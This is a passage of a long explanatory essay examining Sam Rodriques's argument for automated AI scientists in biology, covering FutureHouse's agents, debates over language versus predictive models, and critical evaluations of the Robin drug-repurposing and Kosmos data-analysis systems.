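# Sam Rodriques's case for fully automated AI scientists in biology

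## Why Rodriques thinks biology needs automated scientists

Sam Rodriques is a physicist and bioengineer who builds AI systems to do biological research. He leads two organisations in San Francisco. FutureHouse is a non-profit laboratory that he and the chemist Andrew White founded in 2023, and Edison Scientific is a company they spun out of it in 2025. Both are based on his view that biologists can now run experiments and publish papers faster than anyone can plan, read or interpret them, and that software could do much of that intellectual work.

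Rodriques started out in quantum information theory but, according to Freethink's 2024 interview *Can we automate science?*, came to feel that physics had too few unsolved problems left. He finished a physics PhD at MIT in 2019, in the neuroscientist Ed Boyden's laboratory. His inventions include methods for spatial transcriptomics (measuring which genes are active at each place in a tissue), brain mapping, gene therapy and nanofabrication. In 2020 he became a group leader at the Francis Crick Institute in London. He kept the post until April 2025, although he wrote in *Why I Left European Science* (2025) that he had lived in San Francisco since founding FutureHouse.

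The idea for FutureHouse dates back to Rodriques's PhD. In MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI* (2025), he recalled having the impression that scientists could have all the information they needed to explain the brain and still not have an explanation, because "nobody has time to read all the literature". He also thought that even someone who read it all couldn't assemble it into one theory.

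### What counts as an AI scientist

People apply the term "AI scientist" to almost any software that helps with research. White proposed a stricter test, which appears in FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?*. The system must take a general direction of discovery, choose the intermediate steps itself, and produce experimental results, an analysis and a paper. The paper must describe a novel discovery and be good enough to pass peer review in its field. FutureHouse states that no system, including its own, has fully met this test. White uses the term more loosely in the slides for a talk, *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale* (2026), where he lists FutureHouse's Kosmos as an example of an AI scientist.

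The building block is the language agent, a language model that can call tools, such as a literature search, a database or a piece of code, and act on what they return. PaperQA2, a FutureHouse agent for questions about the scientific literature, runs a search, checks the results, and keeps searching until it has enough for an answer. White had earlier helped build ChemCrow, an agent for planning and executing chemical reactions, and found that access to calculators and chemistry software made a model's answers much better. In Duoto's interview *Meet the Humans Building AI Scientists*, he explained that critics had compared language models to parrots, and that ChemCrow was named after crows because they use tools.

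### The diagnosis of 2022

Rodriques published an essay called "Why is progress in biology so slow?" in December 2022. He focused mainly on research that leads to treatments, and he named three obstacles: speed, knowledge and talent. The editor Niko McCarty reports in *Levers for Biological Progress* that Rodriques thinks slow experiments limit how many ideas biologists can test.

New Savanna's blog post *Language Models and future progress in biology* (2022) preserves most of the section on knowledge in an excerpt. Rodriques argues that the biomedical literature is hard to summarize, because every disease, gene, organism and cell type is a large problem and no textbook can hold them all. He also calls the literature "unreliable by commission", because some published results are wrong and others were made up by researchers desperate to publish.

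He calls the third fault, unreliability by omission, "really pernicious". Suppose a laboratory reports a general strategy for steering nanoparticles to cells that carry a chosen receptor, a protein on the cell's surface. Its paper shows the strategy working for two receptors, HER2 and EGFR, but doesn't mention that the laboratory tried 20 others and failed with every one. Nothing in the paper is false, but a reader who believes the strategy is general will waste months. Omissions can also be innocent, since a laboratory may never notice that its method works only above 50% relative humidity. Rodriques concludes that scientists have to try an experiment to know whether it works, and that learning the real limits of a technique usually takes about six months of working with it.

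From this he predicted that language models would solve the problem of summary within a few years, perhaps within months, and give every laboratory the equivalent of an expert in all of biology. But because the papers are unreliable, he thought AI would for the foreseeable future be better at suggesting experiments and interpreting results than at drawing conclusions from existing literature. He expected this to remain true until laboratory automation was "fully parameterized". McCarty quotes a story from Rodriques that shows what this would require. One of his projects at the Crick failed for six months because a chemical leaching out of a rubber gasket was disrupting an enzyme reaction. To control such an experiment fully, a robot would have to pick up the dish and notice an oily film that should not be there.

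The first half has held up well. Rodriques told Freethink that PhD students and postdocs who compared PaperQA2's articles with Wikipedia's on the same topics found more errors, on average, in Wikipedia. He has since softened the second half a little. In the same interview, he said that if a paper looks doubtful, an AI could rerun the analysis on the original data, which human readers almost never have time to do. That would catch bad statistics but would not recover the 20 failed receptors, since nobody published them.

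### The effort bottleneck

By the time FutureHouse opened, Rodriques had turned the diagnosis into a four-step argument for building automated scientists, which he set out in the founding statement, *Announcing FutureHouse* (2023).

New techniques let biologists test tens or hundreds of thousands of hypotheses in a single experiment, and new software lets them design thousands of proteins in parallel. But no scientist has time to devise tens of thousands of hypotheses, or to read the thousands of biology papers that come out every day. Rodriques thinks language models can do this work because scientists record what they know in language, a point he later expanded into a broader argument against relying on biological data alone. He also stated that engineers could already build every key component of an AI scientist.

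The original claim was that the bottleneck was "not just data or computational power, but human effort, too", which leaves room for other limits. The current FutureHouse website makes the stronger claim that, with 20,000 human genes and thousands of diseases to study, the number of trained minds is the limit on solving biology's biggest problems.

The first two steps don't fit together neatly. A biologist who switches off each human gene separately in one large pooled experiment tests about 20,000 hypotheses but devises only one design. The shortage of hours matters afterwards, when somebody has to work out what the results mean and which to pursue. The pressure at that stage is clearly growing. White points to the falling price of data, with a human genome now costing about $200 to sequence.

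Rodriques's argument depends most on the step from "knowledge is in language" to "language models can do the work." Early evidence came from LitQA, a set of about 250 hard questions on the literature. White told Duoto in March 2025 that paid PhD-level biologists scored about 67% and FutureHouse's models 90%, but added that such questions were closer to trivia than to real science. Rodriques said in the same conversation that the cognitive work, including hypothesis generation, had proved surprisingly easy for the models. Yet he also said that a human-level AI scientist would need data on how people do science, such as recordings of them talking about it, and that almost none exists. This qualifies his premise, because part of what a good biologist knows is never written down.

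### Why FutureHouse kept people and a laboratory

The founding statement also makes an argument about how to train and judge such a system. Programs can master Go, StarCraft or Minecraft because those games have well-defined rules and winning conditions, so a program can play, be scored on the result and improve. Rodriques wrote that science has "no rules, no rewards, and no manual". The closest thing to a correct answer is the judgement of human scientists working on concrete projects. FutureHouse would therefore run its own wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments, where biologists would pursue real discoveries with the AI's help.

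Experiments also guard against an AI system learning from its own output. Rodriques called them an "oracle" in the Freethink interview because they bring in outside information. He warned that a computer simulation of the lab would be a poor substitute, since the AI would end up learning the simulator.

Rodriques's contrast between science and games is now weaker for some narrow tasks. FutureHouse has since used reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by earning rewards, to train agents for narrower jobs such as protein engineering and literature search. White describes rewards that a computer can check automatically, for instance by running code. Some parts of science therefore have a score, but nobody has one for whether a new idea about a disease is true and worth having.

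FutureHouse tracked progress with a "Challenge Book" of tasks that an AI scientist should be able to do. An easy task was to provide primers, the short strands of DNA needed to copy a gene, for inserting the gene for a red fluorescent protein into a particular carrier molecule. A hard one was to explain why one cell in a dataset was not grouping with the others. In November 2023, AI systems could not do even the simplest tasks in the book. Rodriques based his confidence on ChemCrow and similar work from the preceding six months.

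### A ten-year plan, revised after two

The 2023 plan was to build semi-autonomous AIs for research within ten years. Each human scientist could then run 10 or 100 times as many experiments and analyses, and people outside the major centres would gain access to expertise.

Two years later, in *Announcing Edison Scientific* (2025), the founders, Rodriques and White, wrote that they had been too cautious. They had expected to need the full decade to build agents that could do research even semi-autonomously, but the AI scientist they had planned now felt "immediately within reach". They said they had changed their forecast because virtually everything they tried had worked, which surprised them after years of wet-lab biology. They cited agents that beat humans at literature search, and two integrated systems, Robin and Kosmos, that they credited with making new discoveries and doing months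 of work in a day. They were also using the text to launch a company and explain the commercial demand for its product, and they did not report how their agents now performed on the Challenge Book. Still, they clearly moved their forecast earlier, and forecasts in this field have more often had to be revised in that direction.

The revision was much more about AI's ability to reason than its ability to do physical lab work. In 2024 Rodriques told Freethink he was optimistic that robots able to use ordinary lab equipment would arrive within five years, but he thought a robot that could anaesthetise a mouse and inject its tail vein was very far off. He expected AI to be good at hypotheses and analysis long before it could do the bench work.

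### The objection from slow experiments

Critics can object that automating the thinking may speed up research very little if the rest of the work still moves at the pace of people, cells and mice.

McCarty argues for putting effort into faster experiments, cheaper DNA and better instruments. Inserting a piece of DNA into cells, a routine step in molecular biology, takes up to a week, and human cells divide about once a day. Nobody can reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli* without trying it, and hundreds of its own genes still have no known function. McCarty thinks better reasoning cannot fill such gaps without new measurements. He cites Rodriques's 2022 point about speed in support.

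In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, the biologist Ran Blekhman names Rodriques among the optimists he disagrees with. Blekhman also points to institutional delays, saying that it takes 12 to 18 months to win a grant and many more months to get ethical approvals and data agreements. Rodriques has faced this kind of delay himself. He recalls bringing samples to the Crick's sequencing facility on a Friday afternoon and learning that staff would process his request form the week after next, although he could see a suitable machine sitting idle.

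Blekhman's argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering. If a fraction *p* of a project's time goes on thinking, and thinking becomes *s* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI made thinking 100 times faster, a project that is half thinking would run about 2 times faster, and one that is 90% thinking would run about 9 times faster. If thinking takes up only 5% of the project, as Blekhman supposes, the project would shorten by less than a twentieth. The speedup depends almost entirely on *p*, the share of time spent thinking, which neither side has measured. This share must also vary a great deal, since a researcher mining an existing dataset spends nearly all her time on reading and analysis, while one who studies ageing in mice spends most of her time waiting.

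Rodriques's side has a good reply to the formula's assumption that the amount of slow work is fixed. Better thinking can reduce the number of experiments a project needs, or allow several to run at once. Suppose a 100-week project consists of 50 weeks of thinking and ten rounds of bench work at five weeks each. Faster thinking alone shortens it to about 50 weeks. If better choices also halve the number of rounds, it takes about 25 weeks, and if those five rounds can run at the same time, it takes between five and six. Running them at the same time requires more staff and equipment, and it isn't possible when one experiment depends on the result of another.

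There is some evidence that AI can choose well. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs to treat liver fibrosis. He picked two from his own expertise, and the company's Co-Scientist system picked three. In tests on human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs helped, while two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring. This evidence is limited, since it covers only five drugs for one disease and comes from the system's maker. Google DeepMind concludes that ideas have become easy to generate but testing remains slow, and that for much of science "the lab sets the pace".

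Clinical trials, which McCarty expressly leaves aside, are the hardest stage to speed up. OpenAI gives a median of 8.3 years for the clinical development of innovative drugs, out of 12 to 15 years from research to approval. On those figures, even if every other stage were instantaneous, the whole process would be less than twice as fast. Better-chosen drugs should mean fewer failed trials, but, as the drug-development writer Ruxandra Teslo argues in Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, improving a drug's odds doesn't make it faster to prove that the drug works. Testing whether patients stay in remission for five years still takes five years. *Where Is All the A.I.-Driven Scientific Progress?* (2025), an episode of the podcast Hard Fork with Rodriques as a guest, likewise attributes the main delay to new cures to trials, manufacturing and regulation. It describes AI's immediate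 value as using everything already known to plan those expensive experiments.

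## Why he aims at discovery and not only prediction

FutureHouse builds language agents because Rodriques wants software that makes discoveries, and he thinks prediction alone cannot do that. In a Bluesky post, Rodriques (2024) described researchers in AI for science as "all-in" on biological foundation models, which learn from large collections of DNA, protein or cell data and predict more data of the same kind. He had no doubt that these models would be "awesome", but he thought their formats were too rigid for most of biology.

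### Predictions, hypotheses and discoveries

Suppose a model predicts that switching off gene A in a liver cell will halve the measured activity of gene B. A biologist might explain this with the hypothesis that the protein made from gene A attaches to the DNA beside gene B and turns it on. The hypothesis becomes a discovery if nobody knew it before and experiments support it, for instance by showing that deleting the attachment site has the same effect as switching off gene A. The prediction can be right even if the hypothesis is wrong, since A might act on B through a third gene.

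In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) notes that laboratories have confirmed several findings from AI scientists. But she describes the full loop, from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis, as "still often anecdotal".

### What biological foundation models can do

The best-known predictive model in biology is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. Its second version uses a protein's amino acid sequence, along with evolutionary clues from related sequences, to predict the three-dimensional shape into which the protein folds. It has predicted shapes for more than 200 million proteins, according to *The Scientist and the Simulator*, an essay by Du, a research engineer at the company Radical Numerics.

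A protein language model learns from sequences alone. Its developers hide some of a protein's amino acids and train the model to guess them from the rest. Web Directions' *ESMFold2*, a summary of an interview with Alex Rives of the research organisation Biohub, reports that his team found that models trained this way had also learned about protein structure and function. The team's fourth generation of these models, ESM-C, helps researchers predict structures and design new proteins, including antibodies.

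A virtual cell model takes a cell's gene activity and a proposed change, such as a drug or a silenced gene, and predicts the resulting gene activity. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, runs a yearly contest for such models. This year's teams had to predict how six human cell lines would respond to the silencing of chosen genes. The only data they had on those lines came from undisturbed cells (Arc Institute, *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge*, 2026). Biologists need such predictions because they cannot easily experiment on rare cells, or on diseased cells that behave differently in a dish than in the body.

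These models are at very different stages. Rodriques told Hard Fork in December 2025 that the most exciting work in the field was on generative models, which design proteins or antibodies from scratch, and that AlphaFold 3 was probably underhyped. He said the "virtual cell" label was overhyped, because each model covers something very specific and a true simulation of a cell is still far away.

The contest results support him on cells. After the first round, Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* acknowledged that the models did not yet consistently beat simple baselines. The 2026 scoring gives 0 to an entry that always predicts the average response and 1 to a repeat of the real experiment. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*, report a median score of 0.071 on the validation leaderboard. Their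 own entry scored only 0.234 but ranked 123rd of 1,458. *VCBench* (2026), a separate benchmark, describes how even simple linear methods can match the overall trend in gene activity while making substantial errors about which genes change and by how much.

Models of DNA fall somewhere in between. Orvieto (2026) praises their versatility in *Are Current AI Systems Unlocking Knowledge Discovery in Genomics?* but answers the title's question with "perhaps not yet".

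### The argument from three papers

Rodriques set out his case in a January 2025 essay, *AI Needs Natural Language to Give Structure to Biology*. He picked three papers from the contents pages of *Science* and *Nature*. One identified an RNA molecule that mice need for certain kinds of learning. Another showed that mouse melanoma cells release a fatty molecule that stops one type of immune cell from activating another. The third identified enzymes at the connections between neurons that control sleep and waking. He wrote that he struggled to imagine how a foundation model could produce any of them.

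His reasoning has four premises:

1. The insights from which new therapies come look like the findings in these papers.
2. A model with fixed types of input and output can state only what those types express.
3. No structured representation (a fixed format, such as a protein sequence or a table of gene activity) covers all these insights, short of an atom-by-atom model of the whole organism.
4. Natural language does cover them.

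He concludes that language is "ultimately unavoidable for discovery in biology".

The learning paper is his main example. When a mouse has an emotional experience, active neurons produce a long noncoding RNA, meaning a long RNA that the cell does not translate into protein. This RNA changes how the nearby DNA folds. The new folding activates genes that help neurons alter their connections, and without the RNA the mouse cannot learn certain things. Each kind of predictive model could supply a piece of this:

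| Model | What it could output | What it could not state |
|---|---|---|
| DNA model | Neurons probably copy this stretch of DNA into RNA | The RNA refolds the DNA in response to an experience |
| Protein model | The shape of a protein that might bind the RNA | What the RNA does, since it has no amino-acid sequence to feed in |
| Virtual cell model | Certain genes become less active when the RNA is missing | The cause is a change in folding, and the mouse learns less well as a result |

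Rodriques concedes that a model combining RNA levels with genome folding might represent this finding. But that model could not represent the fatty molecule in the melanoma paper, and he worries that "every discovery may need its own representation space". An English sentence, by contrast, can mention an experience, a molecule, a fold and a behaviour together.

The argument is partly true by definition. If a discovery is a statement of how something works, then making one takes a language. The argument's force comes from the premise that therapies depend on such statements. But it leaves out the need for evidence. Rodriques expects language agents to supply "detailed biological hypotheses" like those in the three papers, but in the sleep study, researchers had to breed mice without particular genes before they could claim a discovery.

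### Searching where nobody can list the options

Two months later, in his interview with Duoto, Rodriques put the same point in terms of search. Some problems have well-structured spaces of possible answers. A protein 100 amino acids long has 20<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, far too many to test, but a program can write down any of them, change one letter and compare the results. It can vary the concentrations of chemicals in an experiment in the same way. He said that for such problems researchers can train a foundation model or use Bayesian optimisation, an older method that uses the results so far to pick the next test.

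Nobody can list every possible answer to "why does this mouse forget?" The answer might involve a gene, an infection, the animal's sleep or a fault in the maze. Rodriques calls this set of possible answers a poorly structured space, and thinks language models will bring the real revolution because they can search it.

On Hard Fork, Rodriques said that some groups model the natural world, while FutureHouse models the process of doing science. FutureHouse combines the two kinds of model in four layers. At the top is a human with a quest, such as learning to deliver any gene to any cell in the body. Below the human is the AI scientist, which updates its picture of the problem as it works. The third layer consists of science assistants, agents that the AI scientist uses for single jobs such as literature search or protein design. The bottom layer consists of tools, including predictive models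 such as AlphaFold.

Laboratory experiments are also in the bottom layer, so a low position doesn't make something unimportant.

### Control without explanation

The premise that therapies come from readable insights has a direct opponent in an essay written in 2022 for the Markov Bio website. It starts from the idea that medicine exists to control biological systems. For that, a researcher needs a function

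*f* : *S* × *A* → *S*′,

which takes the present state of a system (*S*) and an action on it (*A*), such as giving a drug, and predicts the state that follows (*S*′). With an accurate enough *f*, a computer could search for the action that moves a patient from illness to health, and nobody would have to understand why it worked.

The essay calls the usual preference for explanations the "mechanistic mind" and argues that it slows medical progress. An explanation simple enough for a person to follow leaves out detail that a large neural network could use. In chess and in language, general systems trained with more data and computation outperformed programs built around human concepts. The essay also notes that knowledge of disease mechanisms grew for decades while the number of drugs approved per research dollar halved about every nine years, a decline that has only recently levelled off.

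Medical history gives this view some support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. A newly designed antibody can also become a medicine without anyone stating a new finding about biology.

But somebody has to choose the protein that the antibody should block, and that choice usually rests on an idea about what drives the disease. Markov Bio itself lists drug targets with genetic evidence linking them to a disease among the reasons the decline in drug approvals stopped. It also admits that experimental data from humans are scarce, and it would start by feeding its model all available scientific publications. The virtual cell scores show that *f* is far from accurate even for cells in a dish. So therapies need an explanation less often than Rodriques's premise suggests, but for now explanations are often the best guide to what is worth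 trying.

### Mechanisms inside predictive models

The premise about fixed outputs leaves out what a model may have learned in order to produce them. The ESM models output amino acids, but their internal calculations also contain information about protein shape. Researchers can extract such information with a probe, a small additional model trained to predict a property from the larger model's internal values.

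Probing has given mixed results. Orvieto cites Ziqi Tang and colleagues, who probed DNA models on tasks about gene regulation and found that the models offered no substantial advantage over methods from the previous decade. A probe also tests only for a property that someone has already thought of and labelled.

Other researchers want the models to give explanations directly. *Virtual Cells*, a position paper from Valence Labs, argues that a useful virtual cell must both predict a response and explain it through changes in how molecules interact. *PertReason* (2026) tests this by pairing the outcome of each intervention with the chain of regulation that leads to it in that type of cell.

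Biologists can also record mechanisms in structured formats such as GO-CAM, which Markov Bio describes. They link the activity of one gene's product to another's, using a fixed vocabulary of causes, places and processes. A GO-CAM diagram could hold much of the RNA story without modelling atoms, so Rodriques goes too far in suggesting that only a whole-organism model would do. His worry does apply to new kinds of finding, since someone has to add any missing term to the vocabulary and define it in words.

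Rodriques wrote that models trained on both language and biological data would be "extremely productive", provided the structured data did not limit the ideas they could represent. Developers have since built several. The Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), a philanthropic organisation, trained a language model called rBio on the output of virtual cell models. CZI's *Reasoning with cells* describes this as turning the cell models into "biology teachers". Istrate, a CZI researcher, gave VentureBeat a reason that fits Rodriques's argument: models built on biological data don't take questions in plain language, so scientists have to find complicated ways to prompt them.

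The best evidence for mixed models comes from C2S-Scale, which learns from both text and gene activity. *Scaling Large Language Models For Next-Generation Single-Cell Analysis* describes how the model screened drugs in two biological settings. It predicted that silmitasertib would make cells display more of the protein fragments by which the immune system recognises them, but only in the presence of interferon, an immune signal. Experiments on human cells that the model had not seen in training confirmed this. The result goes beyond a numerical prediction because it states a new condition under which a drug works, but it falls short of the findings Rodriques picked because it does not explain how the drug and the signal combine.

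### Where language falls short

Language has weaknesses of its own as a medium for discovery. A model that learns biology from papers inherits the errors and omissions that Rodriques complained about in 2022.

Words can also mislead. The blog post *Encounters between life and language* quotes the science writer Philip Ball on the search for a "gene for" homosexuality. Ball argues that "we have no good metaphors" for what genes do, because single genes don't determine such traits in any simple way. A system that reasons with existing phrases like "gene for" may keep looking for a single gene behind a trait.

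Biologists coin new terms when the old ones fail, and a language model could too. But Rodriques claims only that language can represent every concept "that humans are capable of contemplating". That claim leaves out any pattern too complicated for a person to hold in mind, and cells may be full of such patterns. Du writes that a typical human cell contains about 10 billion protein molecules, which take part in between 130,000 and 650,000 types of interaction. A physicist can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure, ignoring the individual molecules. Nobody has found a similarly small set of variables for the cell, where a single interaction may decide whether it becomes cancerous. Scientists deal with this complexity in their papers by adding tables, images and equations to the text.

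### The scientist and the simulator

Du argues that research needs both "scientists" and "simulators". Her scientists are language models that read, reason, propose hypotheses and design experiments. Her simulators are models that learn how a physical system behaves from data about it, and they are needed in fields where theory is too weak for reasoning to be enough. She thinks biology needs simulators more than almost any other field but has some of the least developed ones, because laboratory data are noisy and slow and expensive to collect.

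Her simulators also depend on earlier science. AlphaFold relied on what biologists knew about evolution, and Google DeepMind's weather model GraphCast learned from the output of decades of physics-based forecasting.

Language agents have begun to build simulators themselves. Wang and colleagues produced their virtual cell entry by having such agents run 4,550 computer experiments over 34 days, for about $7,700. The agents searched for public datasets, read papers and code, and more than doubled their first score. The largest gain came after the human researcher noticed that one of the six measures in the score had stayed at zero. The agents ended with a better predictor of gene activity but no explanation of why any cell responds as it does.

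Rodriques's claim is strongest as a claim about what an AI scientist needs. To work across biology, an AI scientist needs language to ask open questions, connect results that come in different formats, and state an answer that other scientists can test. It also needs predictive models and experiments to supply what the literature lacks. His stronger doubt, that foundation models could produce rich biological insights at all, fits models that handle only one kind of data, but it is harder to defend now that developers are combining such data with language, as he recommended.

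## What full automation means, and how far Robin and Kosmos go

Automating research means automating both the thinking (reading, forming hypotheses, choosing experiments and interpreting results) and the bench work. Rodriques chose to start with the thinking. He told Duoto that many people assume FutureHouse focuses on automating the wet lab, but that "the biggest opportunities are actually on the cognitive side".

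### Thinking before hands

When Rodriques began planning an AI scientist in 2022, he first sorted tasks by whether they were easier for people or for machines. Flipping burgers is easy for people and hard for robots, while mathematical proof looked like the opposite. He attributes the difference to evolution, which has been refining animals' senses and movements for about 500 million years, whereas human-style reasoning is only a few million years old.

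Bench work depends heavily on the older skills. A biologist tilts a tube to the light at the right angle to see what is in it, which Rodriques says is hard for a robot with a camera. A robot that can't do this is unlikely to detect a contaminant like the one that delayed his project at the Crick by six months.

He also thinks most laboratory automation is poorly suited to basic research. Rodriques compares it to an assembly line built to make 100,000 identical cars, where some of the specialised robots have to be thrown out if the wheels change size. He thinks basic research is more like building a car for the first time, which calls for a machine shop, because a graduate student often does each experiment only once. He expects AI to run assembly-line laboratories better than people do, since people struggle to keep track of dozens of experimental conditions. But such a laboratory can't easily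 switch to an experiment that nobody planned for.

Humanoid robots interest Rodriques because he thinks they suit one-off experiments better than large specialised systems do. For now, people design and perform most of FutureHouse's experiments. He expects AI to assist them next, and general-purpose robots guided by AI to come later.

The founders' language moved toward autonomy faster than the lab work did. In 2023 they planned "semi-autonomous" AIs. The abstract of the Robin preprint, from May 2025, calls the approach "semi-autonomous" but also describes Robin as the first AI system to "autonomously discover and validate" a drug candidate. By November 2025 the subtitle of the Kosmos report was "An AI Scientist for Autonomous Discovery". People still did the physical experiments for both systems, so "autonomous" describes only the intellectual steps.

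### Robin and a disease of the eye

Robin takes the name of a disease and proposes existing drugs that might treat it. FutureHouse tried it on dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), which threatens the sight of about 1.5 million Americans and has few treatments. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of three agents. Crow runs quick literature searches, Falcon writes longer reports, and Finch analyses data by writing code.

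Robin began with 151 papers and listed ten mechanisms that might cause AMD, each with a laboratory test for drugs that act on it. A language model then judged the proposals in pairs. The winning proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells behind the light-sensitive cells of the eye. RPE cells eat the worn-out tips that the light-sensitive cells shed every day. This process, called phagocytosis, works less well in people with AMD. Robin proposed looking for drugs that make RPE cells eat more of the tips.

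After reviewing about 400 more papers, Robin suggested 30 drugs and ranked them in another tournament. The judge compared 300 of the 435 possible pairs. A statistical model turned the wins into a strength for each drug, so that a drug of strength *a* should beat one of strength *b* with probability *a*/(*a* + *b*). On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten were also in human experts' top ten. That agreement is partly by design, because FutureHouse had used experts' choices to create the judge's instructions.

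FutureHouse's scientists tested the top five candidates on a line of human RPE cells. (*Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, the announcement by Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), gives the number as ten.) Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensitive cells, but the team used beads that were easier to get and that glow once a cell has swallowed them. The cells spent an hour with a drug and three more with the beads, and then a machine measured how brightly each cell glowed. Finch's analysis and a human analysis both showed that the compound Y-27632 increased phagocytosis. Y-27632 blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal scaffolding.

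Robin next proposed sequencing the RNA of treated cells to see which genes the drug affected. The scientists did so, and Finch found that the gene *ABCA1* was three times as active as in untreated cells. Its protein pumps cholesterol and other fats out of the cell, and a related gene, *ABCA4*, was already a drug target in macular degeneration. The experiment does not establish that the pump causes the rise in phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues also say further work must show whether the changes are specific to Y-27632 or accompany any large rise in phagocytosis.

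In the second round the team tested ten more of Robin's suggestions. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

The size of ripasudil's effect is uncertain. Finch calculated that the drug increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold, but a human scientist analysing the same data found an increase of only 1.75-fold. The gap is hard to explain, because the methods were similar and the human's one extra step, subtracting background light, removed very little. An article in the newsletter The Batch, *Put the Lab in the Loop*, gives Robin's figure as 1.89-fold, apparently from the later published version, and the human's as 1.75-fold. The original 7.5-fold figure was therefore probably a mistake.

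The smaller figures also weaken the claim that Robin improved its hypothesis between rounds. Y-27632 had already nearly doubled phagocytosis, so ripasudil no longer looks clearly better. The team also used ripasudil at five times the concentration of Y-27632. Ripasudil's practical advantage is that it is an approved eye drug.

*Nature* published the work in May 2026. The published version includes tests on primary human RPE cells and a second candidate, KL001, which Robin proposed as a way to increase phagocytosis by altering the cells' daily clock. All of this evidence comes from cells. The team has not tested the drugs on patients with dry AMD, and any treatment would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials, according to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

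### Had anyone proposed it before?

Ghareeb and colleagues write in the preprint's abstract that nobody had proposed ripasudil for dry AMD. In the discussion, they claim more narrowly that Robin was the first to suggest ROCK inhibitors for dry AMD based on their effect on phagocytosis. They say others had already suggested these drugs for wet AMD, in which abnormal blood vessels grow in the eye.

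Most parts of the idea had already been published. Mao and Finnemann's *Acute RhoA/Rho Kinase Inhibition Is Sufficient to Restore Phagocytic Capacity* (2021) reported that Y-27632 made rat RPE cells take in 2.6 times as much material, even though the cells lacked a receptor they need for engulfing it. One paper in Robin's search had reported that Y-27632 helped sluggish RPE cells from human donors engulf material.

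Two other groups had connected ROCK inhibitors with AMD. Kamao, Miki and Kiryu hoped that Y-27632 would help AMD patients whose RPE layer had torn (*ROCK Inhibitor-Induced Promotion of Retinal Pigment Epithelial Cell Motility during Wound Healing*, 2019). The closest precedent for ripasudil itself is *Ripasudil alleviated the inflammation of RPE cells* (2020), in which Gao, Li and colleagues showed that the drug reduced inflammation in the same human cell line that FutureHouse used. They described such inflammation as a cause of AMD, but did not single out dry AMD or study phagocytosis.

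The narrow claim therefore still holds after these comparisons, though the advance was small. The neuroscientist Konrad Kording told Tran, in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, that anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. White replied to similar criticism that people were calling the idea "obvious in retrospect", which meant they believed it. The FutureHouse team conceded that it was not yet a "move-37" moment, a reference to a startling move the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion in 2016.

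The effort bottleneck would lead one to expect short steps like these. Ghareeb and colleagues give the example of dabrafenib, a cancer drug. Scientists understood how it worked by 2010, but it took them another ten years and a screen of many drugs to discover that the same action protects hearing.

### How Kosmos works

A language model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, which restricted how many steps Robin could take. Kosmos, released in November 2025, gets round this with a structured world model, a shared record that its agents keep updating. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), in *Kosmos*, describe how a run proceeds:

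1. A scientist supplies a broad objective and a dataset of up to about 5 gigabytes.
2. Kosmos assigns up to ten tasks to copies of two agents, one that writes code to analyse the data and one that searches the literature.
3. It adds summaries of their results to the world model, then consults the model to choose the next tasks.
4. After as many as 20 such cycles, lasting up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports. Every statement cites either a paper or the code behind it.

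In an average run, Kosmos reads 1,500 papers and writes 42,000 lines of code, nearly ten times as much code as Robin wrote. The original Kosmos could not order experiments or download public datasets for comparison, and scientists could not redirect it partway through a run.

### How often Kosmos is right

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports. Expert scientists tried to confirm each one with their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. The counts below are whole numbers inferred from the published percentages and the total of 102.

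| Type of statement | Accurate | Implied count |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 |
| Synthesis | 57.9% | 11 of 19 |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 |

Kosmos did worst on synthesis statements, which are the closest to discoveries because they interpret the data and the literature together. Mitchener and colleagues think this is probably because it confuses statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. The estimate is rough because there were only 19 such statements. If they were a random sample, the true accuracy rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. The result also fits poorly with Rodriques's 2022 forecast that AI would be better at interpreting results than at drawing conclusions from papers.

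Each discovery in a Kosmos report rests on about 25 claims. At the overall error rate, about five of them would be wrong. A mistake in the central interpretation matters far more than one in a background fact.

### Six months of work in a day

Seven scientists who received results from 20-cycle runs estimated that the findings would have taken them 6.14 months on average. In the company's announcement, *Kosmos* (2025), Rodriques and Hinks admit that such estimates are "intrinsically suspect" and offer two checks.

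The first is a count of tasks. If a scientist needs 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do an analysis, then 1,500 papers take 375 hours and 166 analyses take 332. The total is 707 hours, or about 4.1 months at 174 working hours a month. This measures how much work Kosmos did, not how much of it was worth doing. A good biologist might reach the same finding after 50 papers and ten analyses.

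The other check avoids that problem. Kosmos reproduced three findings that scientists had already made, and the original work had taken about four months for each. Rodriques and Hinks acknowledge that they don't know how much of that time the scientists had spent on the finding. None of these figures includes the time people spent collecting the data before Kosmos started.

Longer runs seemed to produce more, but the estimated working time only about doubled between cycle 5 and cycle 20. Rodriques and Hinks say longer runs are also more likely to go down "rabbit holes", and they suspect that beyond some length a run would start to lose value.

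### Two of the seven discoveries

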